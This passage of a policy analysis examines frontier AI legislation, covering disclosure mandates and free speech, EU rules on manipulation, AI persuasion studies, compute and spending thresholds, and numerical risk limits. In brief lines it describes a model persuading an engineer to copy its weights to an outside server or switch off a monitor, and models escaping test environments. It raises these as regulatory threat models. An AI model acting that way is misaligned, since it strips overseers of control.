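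The best reply is that the bill lets each developer set its own risk thresholds, so developers don't have to adopt the government's opinion of what is dangerous. Customers also have a commercial reason to know whether a model is safe. A court accepted a similar argument in March 2026, when Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block a California law on training data that xAI had challenged. He reasoned that information about how a model was trained helps people choose between products. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*, and according to Sokhansanj and Arnold he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that xAI's appeal was still undecided on November 28.

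Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments. Under a frontier AI law, that would mean a company publishes which tests it ran, the scores, the safeguards in use and the thresholds it chose. Predictions about misuse could go to the regulator in confidence. Confidentiality would not remove the constitutional problem, because in 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked a California requirement that online services prepare reports for the state on whether they exposed children to harmful content. But those reports required opinions about other people's speech, which a report on whether a model can escape its test environment does not. A national security regulator also has a stronger reason to ask for such a report.

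For weapons assistance, the most defensible mandate therefore combines safeguards with factual disclosure and leaves bans to criminal law, which can require proof of intent. This might let an occasional dangerous answer through without penalty, but a ban would be unlikely to do much better, because the user would already have the answer by the time a regulator found it and proved its case.

### How Europe defines harmful manipulation

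The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which it defines as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. This can involve persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The code emphasizes long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and it mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

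A developer that signs the code must first gather outside evidence, such as research and reports of past incidents. It must then test its model, work out how the model could cause the harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. Tests might include experiments in which people answer questions before and after talking to the model. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it wrote in advance, reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, and keeps monitoring the model once it is on sale.

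The code applies to a model's general ability to change minds, so nobody has to rule on any particular message. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives a complaint about a post has to decide whether that post is illegal. Under the code, a thousand accurate, polite messages might affect the assessment far more than a false post that convinces nobody, if the model had selected each message to exploit information about its reader. This keeps the AI Office out of most disputes about truth, but someone still has to decide when persuasion becomes harmful, and the code gives little guidance on that.

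Developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs with catastrophic risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks and said it would address it through its usage rules instead. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. Both companies signed the European code, which requires them to assess manipulation even though OpenAI's own framework no longer tracks it.

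### How well AI persuades people

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiment, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. On a scale from 0 to 100, they compared the opinions of people whom a model had tried to persuade with those of a control group. The setup optimized most heavily for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start.

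Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

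Models had smaller effects on Americans' views of real candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a model before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for television advertisements. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because Americans already had firm opinions about their candidates.

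Evidence on personal targeting, which the European code singles out, is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. The British experiment was far larger and found almost no benefit from targeting, so targeting probably matters less than many people fear, at least with the basic personal data these studies used.

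These experiments also paid people to hold the conversation, which a campaign cannot easily do. If a tenth of American voters had a conversation that moved them four points, the national average would move by only 0.4 points. A covert experiment came closer to the hidden influence the code describes. In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. In a draft paper, they reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators objected when they learned of the experiment, and the researchers decided not to publish, so the figure deserves caution.

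A model's ability to persuade can also do good. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that a short conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A limit on how persuasive a model may be would also have prevented this benefit.

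### Manipulation under American law

An American regulator could not simply copy the European approach. The First Amendment protects political persuasion more strongly than any other speech, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a deliberate lie does not lose protection merely because it is false. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive AI-generated election material. A court would probably also strike down a cap on a model's ability to persuade voters, because the experiments do not show an effect large enough to justify it and the court would see narrower options.

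Narrower options include prosecuting fraud and requiring campaigns to disclose when a voter is talking to a machine, a fact that hardly anyone disputes. Congress could also fund CAISI to measure how persuasive each new frontier model is and to publish the results itself, which would compel nobody to speak. The measurements would be useful even without a power to restrict the model, because the best current evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced.

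One kind of manipulation that belongs in a catastrophic-risk mandate is a model persuading one of its developer's engineers to copy its weights to an outside server or switch off a monitor. The July definition could cover this as evading the developer's control. The regulator's case would not depend on whether the model's argument was true or what opinion it expressed, so the free-speech objection would be much weaker than it would be for manipulation in an election.

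## Which developers and models are covered

A coverage threshold determines which companies a regulator oversees. It is separate from a limit on risk, which determines what the regulator may demand of those companies. In banking law, for example, an American bank with $250 billion in assets faces stricter federal supervision, though it did nothing wrong by growing that large. Separate rules on how much capital it must hold determine whether it is taking too much risk. Similarly, a company that trains a very large model may have to report to an AI regulator even if the model turns out to be harmless.

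Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about both kinds of limit in autumn 2024. The experts disagreed about how much to rely on training compute. Compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it, but companies can game compute thresholds, which can also quickly become ineffective. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The US and European laws are consistent with that view, since they require developers who cross their compute thresholds to assess and report but do not ban the systems.

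### Counting training compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using the formula C = 6ND. C is the total number of operations, D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) the model processes in training, and N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers the model uses for each token. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per active parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

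N counts only active parameters because many models send each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 4 × 10¹³ tokens. The training compute is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 20% above the US threshold of 10²⁶ and 12 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

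A regulator can check the company's figure against its chip records. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, this training run would occupy 20,000 H100s for nearly six months. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $170 million, not counting staff, experiments and failed runs.

CSIS traces the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. No publicly known model had reached that level by then, so the number was a guess about where new dangers might begin. The U.S. House of Representatives' July FRONTIER Act prints it as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations and would cover practically every general-purpose model. The summary from Congresswoman Trahan's office gives 10²⁶, and a court would almost certainly read the bill that way.

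### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If matching the model in the example later takes only a third as much, a company could do it with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would be just as dangerous, but it would fall below the US threshold, though still above the EU one.

This could happen quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed to match the example model would fall below 10²⁶ operations after about two months, reach 4 × 10²⁵ after 13 and fall below 10²⁵ after 29.

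Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured algorithmic progress came from methods that help most at large scale, so small models have improved far more slowly than the average suggests. But METR estimates that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled within a year, so a rate based on data up to 2023 may now be too low.

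A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10²⁵. The US threshold could therefore cover dozens of ordinary models while missing a more dangerous one that was trained more efficiently.

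One solution is a relative threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected this to cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. But the threshold would rise whenever somebody used more compute than any previous training run, so a model that can help make a virus could fall below it without becoming any safer.

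Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to deal with. Suppose the company uses its large model to write 10¹³ tokens of training text, then uses them to train a smaller model with 10¹¹ active parameters. By the same formula, training the smaller model takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. The smaller model may still gain much of the larger model's ability.

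Whether a model is covered can depend on which computation the law counts. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the larger model used another 10²⁵ operations to write the smaller model's training text. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts compute spent on generating training data. This brings the smaller model's total to 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't mention generated data, but even if it were counted, the total would be far below 10²⁶.

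The July bill addresses distillation only in its provisions on emergency orders. By default, an emergency order against a model also applies to later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it would not bind a rival that had distilled the model independently.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, can add a lot of ability for little compute. The July bill rightly counts that compute toward the total. The 6ND formula underestimates it because it leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts, many of which the developer may discard. Even with a perfect count, a capable model can stay below the threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek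 then used reinforcement learning to turn it into R1, which rivaled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding in January 2025. The company put the cost of that extra training at about $294,000.

Counting later training also makes it less clear who has trained a frontier model. The July bill adds the compute a developer uses to modify a model to the compute used in the original training run. A startup that spent $1,000 adapting someone else's freely available model, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, might therefore count as a frontier developer and have to publish a report before releasing its version. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

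None of these thresholds includes the compute used to run a model. A company can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and choosing the best attempt. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, with several such techniques, using 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could make up for about ten times less training compute. With that extra compute, a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations might match the one in the example on suitable tasks. The July bill requires a new public report when a developer significantly changes how it deploys a model, such as by adding a feature, but only if the model is already above the threshold.

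### Revenue and spending tests

The July bill uses financial criteria to set how demanding a developer's duties are. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said in Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

| Tier in the July FRONTIER Act | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Public report on each new model it deploys; incident reports |
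| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Frontier AI framework, yearly audit, registration, summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Assessment by a licensed private verifier |

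Revenue and spending both cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Spending includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, but the definition does not mention the cost of running models for customers. Because security and evaluation count, a company spending just under $1 billion could enter a stricter tier by hiring more safety testers, though few companies will be that close.

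Under California's SB 53, only revenue determines whether a frontier developer is large. The developer and its affiliates must have taken in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The federal draft of June 2026 used the same figure, according to Roll Call, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definitions largely followed the state laws. The draft's sponsors switched to the combined test in July.

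The two tests can give opposite results. A developer that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI development would be large under the July federal bill but not in California. One that earns $600 million a year and spends $250 million would be large in California but not under the federal bill, because its three-year spending of $750 million is too low. It could still afford the $170 million training run in the example.

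The most serious gap in the federal test is that a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending figures. A company that spent $20 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. This could happen. When Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said it would release no product before superintelligence. Investors gave it about $3 billion within a year. Under the July bill, a company like that would only have to report incidents. It would need no framework, audit or verifier, and it would not have to publish a report on its model until it made the model available to others.

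The revenue test presumably exists to protect startups, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI has enough money to comply. Congress could therefore remove the test from the large tier without burdening small companies.

The bill's definition of "affiliate" also needs correcting. It covers companies linked "through an intermediary", whereas California's covers direct and indirect control. Read literally, the federal version would exclude a parent that owns a developer directly, so a rich company could put its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with few sales and keep its own revenue out of the calculation. A court might interpret the definition more broadly, but it would be easier to add "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

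### Regulating companies instead of models

Some researchers think the law should focus on companies. Under a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a company's characteristics, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute, would trigger regulation. The rules would mostly cover the company's procedures and activities, with a smaller role for rules about particular models and uses.

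The case for regulating developers rather than individual models is strong because many of the risks come from how a company works. Poor security, for instance, exposes all of a company's models to theft. Developers also update their models constantly, so a regulator that covers individual models must keep deciding whether each update counts as a new one. A company could even avoid a compute threshold by dividing its work among several models that each fall just below it. A spending threshold would be much harder to evade, because the company would have to hide a billion dollars of spending from investors and tax authorities.

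Company-based coverage matters most for models used only internally. A model that does its developer's own AI research may never be released, and the company may have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. The AI Act covers such models poorly because its duties for general-purpose models depend on the developer placing the model on the EU market. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service provided to others and don't affect people's rights.

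The American laws already regulate companies to some extent. Brookings describes California's framework as a company-wide plan. The July FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, and the verifier's assessment also covers internal use. By contrast, the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal covers any developer whose systems cross a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

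The July bill's company tests apply only after a developer has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer's framework need cover only models above that threshold. The framework would not have to cover the distilled model in the earlier example, even if the developer spent $50 billion a year on AI and used that model to run its laboratories. Under a properly company-based law, the framework would apply to any model whose use could cause a catastrophe.

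Spending is an imperfect guide to danger too. A carmaker might spend $1 billion on self-driving software that could never help anyone make a weapon, so a company-based test should probably count only spending on general-purpose models. A small organization might also build a dangerous model. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, released Evo 2, a model that can write DNA sequences. Training its 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion units of DNA took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, but another team might not.

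Neither the July bill's spending tiers nor its compute threshold would cover such a team, and the bill's definition of a frontier model requires general abilities. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and training Evo 2 took more than 20 times that many. Congress could restore that threshold alongside a company-based test, since neither alone would cover both a secretive laboratory with a huge budget and a cheap model with a dangerous specialty.

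### Raising the thresholds but not lowering them

The Under Secretary must review the July bill's thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. After two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, matching the example model's ability would take an eighth of the compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds in response.

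A power only to raise the thresholds conflicts with the bill's own aim of covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others, because it can remove harmless models from coverage but cannot add dangerous ones. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which usually make smaller models more dangerous and so are a reason to lower the compute threshold. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for staying flexible as capabilities change, but that flexibility applies to the methods verifiers use, not to who is covered.

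A power to lower the thresholds carries risks. A startup that deliberately stayed below 10²⁶ operations could suddenly become regulated, and investors might avoid companies that could face this. An official with unlimited discretion could cover thousands of university laboratories, or choose a threshold to include a company the administration disliked.

These reasons justify limiting the power to lower thresholds, but not leaving it out. The revenue and spending tests already protect small firms. If the compute threshold fell to 3 × 10²⁵, a startup above it would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need an auditor or a verifier. A power to raise thresholds can also be abused, since an official close to the industry could set the compute threshold at 10²⁸ and exempt almost every developer. Someone could challenge that increase in court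 under the bill's criterion, and a later official could probably repeal it, but could not set the threshold below the original 10²⁶.

The power to cover smaller firms helps only if the regulator is willing to use it, as US bank regulation illustrates. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter federal rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve apply those rules to banks with as little as $100 billion, but the Federal Reserve chose lighter requirements for most of them. Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the lighter approach had weakened supervision.

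The EU gives its regulator more freedom than California does to change which models are covered. The Commission can change the compute threshold as technology improves, and can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

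Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold to as little as 10²⁵ operations, after publishing evidence and with the same 180-day delay the bill requires for increases. That would cover the model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations but not the distilled one trained with 6 × 10²⁴. To cover models like the distilled one, the Under Secretary would need the power to designate individual models when government tests find dangerous abilities comparable to those of models already covered. To avoid the Federal Reserve's mistake, the law could require the Under Secretary to publish a decision, with reasons, within a fixed time whenever government testers recommend designation.

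## How much risk is acceptable

Once a law covers a developer, the regulator must know how much risk that developer may take. A risk threshold is the largest chance of catastrophe that the public will tolerate. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have used such limits for decades. The state AI laws contain none, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead compare each model's risk with its benefits.

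### The parts of a risk threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold by the probability and severity of harm. For example, a law could require that a developer's models add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. This rule also specifies the type of harm and the period, and it limits the risk that the models add, not the total risk of such attacks.

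Changing any of these parts changes how strict the limit is. A terrorist might need three years to build a weapon with a model's help, so a limit on deaths within a year of release would miss the attack. Strictness also depends on the range of accidents the limit covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each of 30 expected casualties per million launches. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced them with a single limit of 100 per million for all three, which left the total risk allowed almost unchanged.

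For dangers that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit how much AI increases the risk. They would state the limit as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It is hard to choose what to compare the model with. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same help with a virus, a developer can argue that its own model adds nothing, and every developer could make that argument about the others while the total risk kept rising. Even if each of ten developers added only the permitted 1 in 100,000, the total would rise by 1 in 10,000, so a regulator concerned with the total would have to divide it among them.

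### Arguments for and against a number

Setting a numerical risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing its test results, that the risk is acceptable. It lets a regulator compare the risks of cyberattacks and pandemics in the same units, so that developers don't spend heavily on one danger and neglect a larger one. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper safeguards. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are better placed than companies to choose the limit, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

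The main objection to the proposal, which its proponents raise themselves, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since developers know what their models can do while intelligence agencies know who is trying to build weapons. A general-purpose model has more possible uses than anyone can list. A strict limit also rewards companies for producing low estimates, which is easy when an estimate depends mostly on judgment.

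Risk assessments can go wrong even in aviation, which has good data. In its safety analysis of the 737 MAX, Boeing rated unintended activation of the plane's flight-control software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. For now, they would mainly help set capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A company could also estimate the risk of a release directly. If the estimate were above the limit, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests, and the regulator might have a veto. Specific requirements like these work better in a statute than a general instruction to "consider" the estimate, because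 a court can tell whether a company gave notice.

The European Union's Code of Practice later took a similar approach. Signatories must define risk levels by what a model can do and leave a safety margin, and they may add estimates of probability. In 2025 Deepika Raman and colleagues argued in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that governments should aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds instead of waiting for better data.

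The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed risk thresholds with nuclear, aviation and AI experts at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to their account, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants doubted that AI could copy those industries' approach, because AI systems keep changing and have little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair reply, although AI developers know less about how their systems will be used than reactor designers did.

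### How other regulators chose their numbers

Aviation has the best-known limit. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises manufacturers that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Catastrophic here means at least two deaths, usually with the loss of the plane. The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, not to the overall crash rate.

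The number dates from the Concorde program, and European guidance explains the reasoning behind it. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Engineers assumed that a plane had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. The 100 was a round guess, but the accident rate came from a real record, which frontier AI does not have.

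The one-in-a-billion figure is only guidance. The regulation requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable" and that none result from a single failure. The FAA also warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. An AI law could likewise put a phrase in the statute and a number in guidance that the regulator can revise. It could also require that no single failed safeguard lead to a catastrophe, which the regulator could enforce even if nobody trusted the probability estimates.

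The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already face. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for one living within 10 miles. At the death rates of the time, this meant an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year for accidental death and 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer. The commission uses the goals mainly to decide whether plants in general need a new safety rule.

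Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, proposed a limit for accidents that kill many people in its 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable under this limit if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site beside a housing estate. HSE was moving the framework to new web pages in 2025 and said it did not intend to change the principles.

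That limit came from a political decision. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials studied the refineries and gas terminals on Canvey Island, near London. Parliament discussed the reports. After the companies made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE then used that level as a benchmark for other sites.

Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from one another, according to Koessler and colleagues. Many set the acceptable risk to an individual at 1 in a million a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, however, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Legislators who copy another industry would therefore still have to choose among limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

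### Extending the British limit

HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the tolerated frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, then F = 0.01/N, where F is the frequency per year and N is the number of deaths. The limit for a disaster that kills a million people would then be 1 in 100 million a year.

This is an illustration, not British policy. It assumes that a limit for one industrial site also suits one AI developer, that deaths anywhere in the world count equally, and that a rule for accidents that kill 50 people still makes sense for one that kills a million. HSE warns that its criteria may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

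The assumption of proportionality matters most. Under it, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as ten that kill 100 each. The Dutch nuclear regulator is more averse to large accidents. Its limit for ten deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year, and each tenfold increase in deaths reduces the tolerated frequency a hundredfold. The limit for a million deaths is therefore 1 in 1,000 trillion a year, ten million times stricter than the extended British limit. No developer could demonstrate a risk that low, so in practice the Dutch rule would ban any activity that could plausibly kill a million people.

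A simpler calculation for extinction avoids the extrapolation. Because extinction kills everyone, its probability adds to each person's risk of death. HSE's limit for a risk imposed on the public is 1 in 10,000 a year for each person. An extinction risk above that level would be intolerable as a risk to one person, even before counting everyone else's deaths.

### The FRONTIER Act's test

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't prescribe a way to weigh a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk, but the natural way is to compare expected values. Let B be the model's expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss if one happens. The expected loss is p × L, so the benefits outweigh the risk when p is less than B/L. The tolerated probability rises with the expected benefit.

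To put B and L in the same units, a verifier would need a value for human life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses $14.2 million, in 2025 dollars. This figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

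Suppose a model will produce $10 billion in benefits over a year, and the catastrophe would kill a million people. Counting only the deaths, at $14.2 million each, the loss L is $14.2 trillion. The tolerated probability is $10 billion divided by $14.2 trillion, or about 1 in 1,400. If the expected benefit rose to $100 billion, the tolerated probability would rise to about 1 in 140, although the people at risk would be no safer.

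| Deaths in one event | British limit, extended | Dutch nuclear limit, extended | July FRONTIER test, with $10 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | No limit |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | About 7 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion | About 1 in 1,400 |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 1 in 820 billion | About 1 in 7 × 10²² | About 1 in 12 million |

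The table shows the probability tolerated in one year. For a million deaths, the FRONTIER test is about 70,000 times more permissive than the extended British limit. The test sets no limit for small catastrophes. Valued at $14.2 million each, 700 deaths total slightly less than $10 billion, so a model certain to cause an incident of that size could still pass. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend such a model as an imminent risk, but a verifier who followed the arithmetic would have no reason to fail it.

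The result depends heavily on inputs that people can dispute. In February 2026 the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its two-year-old guidance on valuing lives, partly because the method might appear to inflate the benefits of regulation. An AI developer would have the opposite incentive, to choose a low value for life and a high one for its product. A value of life estimated from small risks to individuals also leaves out much of what a society would lose if a million people died at once.

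The bill doesn't define "anticipated benefits" either. If profit counts, an optimistic sales forecast would justify more risk. The bill also leaves unclear whether to measure benefits against having no AI or against the next-best model. If a rival's safer product already provides $9.5 billion of the $10 billion, the new model adds only $500 million, and the tolerated probability falls from 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 28,000. Comparing with the next-best model makes more sense, because customers would keep the other $9.5 billion if the regulator blocked the new one.

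There is a serious case for weighing benefits. Suppose a model would save 100,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. A fixed limit of 1 in 100 million on that chance would block the model, even though its expected death toll would be 1,000 and blocking it would lead to far more deaths on average than it prevented.

Koessler and colleagues suggest counting benefits when the regulator sets the risk limit, instead of each time a company wants to exceed it. International shipping regulators did something similar when they worked out how much risk society accepts in aviation per dollar of revenue and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since it leaves out most of the value of a scientific discovery, but counting benefits in advance would at least stop each company from arguing for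 its own exception.

The FRONTIER test also allows a developer to leave out cheap safeguards. If a model's benefits are $10 billion and its expected loss is $5 billion, it passes. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would cut the expected loss by $2.5 billion, but the test would not require it. British law would, because even when risk is below the intolerable level, a company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. This principle is known as "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for major chemical sites, adds that this judgment should account for the possibility of many people dying at once. Congress could keep its benefit test but add a limit on risk that no benefit could justify exceeding, and a duty for developers to adopt reasonable safeguards below that limit.

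### Who bears the risk and who can consent

A patient who takes a risky drug bears the risk and gets the benefit. With frontier AI, the developer and its customers get much of the benefit, but an AI-enabled pandemic would also kill people who had never used a computer. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* makes the same point about chemical plants and concludes that decisions about such risks need a collective public judgment. The FRONTIER test adds up benefits and risks regardless of who receives them.

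Other regulators set different risk limits for different groups of people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive tolerates a risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 a year for workers in dangerous jobs, ten times its limit for the public. The justification is that workers are paid and can leave, at least in principle. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes them. That ratio is rough, because he inferred preferences from accident statistics and people may not have known the odds.

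Nobody could ask every person on Earth to consent to a frontier model, and if everyone had to agree, one refusal would stop it. Elected governments usually consent on people's behalf, as British ministers did for the residents of Canvey Island. But Congress represents only about 4% of the people a global catastrophe could kill. An international agreement on a maximum risk would be more legitimate, but governments disagree about much smaller matters and are unlikely to reach one soon. Until then, Congress could at least require that deaths abroad count as much as deaths at home. The July bill does not specify this.

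Consent through a legislature also depends on people knowing what risk they are accepting. When British officials considered publishing tolerable levels of nuclear risk in the 1980s, some experts objected that most people could not understand the numbers or preferred to believe there was no risk. The Health and Safety Executive published them anyway, because it believed the public ought to have an accurate account. Under the July bill, a developer would publish its framework and assessment results but would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so voters could learn that a verifier had approved a model without learning whether the accepted risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

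### Irreversible harm and uncertain estimates

Because extinction is irreversible, even a small yearly risk adds up. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of extinction over a century is about 1%. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger safety margins for more severe and irreversible harms. A regulator could apply this by limiting the total risk over several decades and dividing that limit among the years, so that a risky year reduces the risk allowed in later ones.

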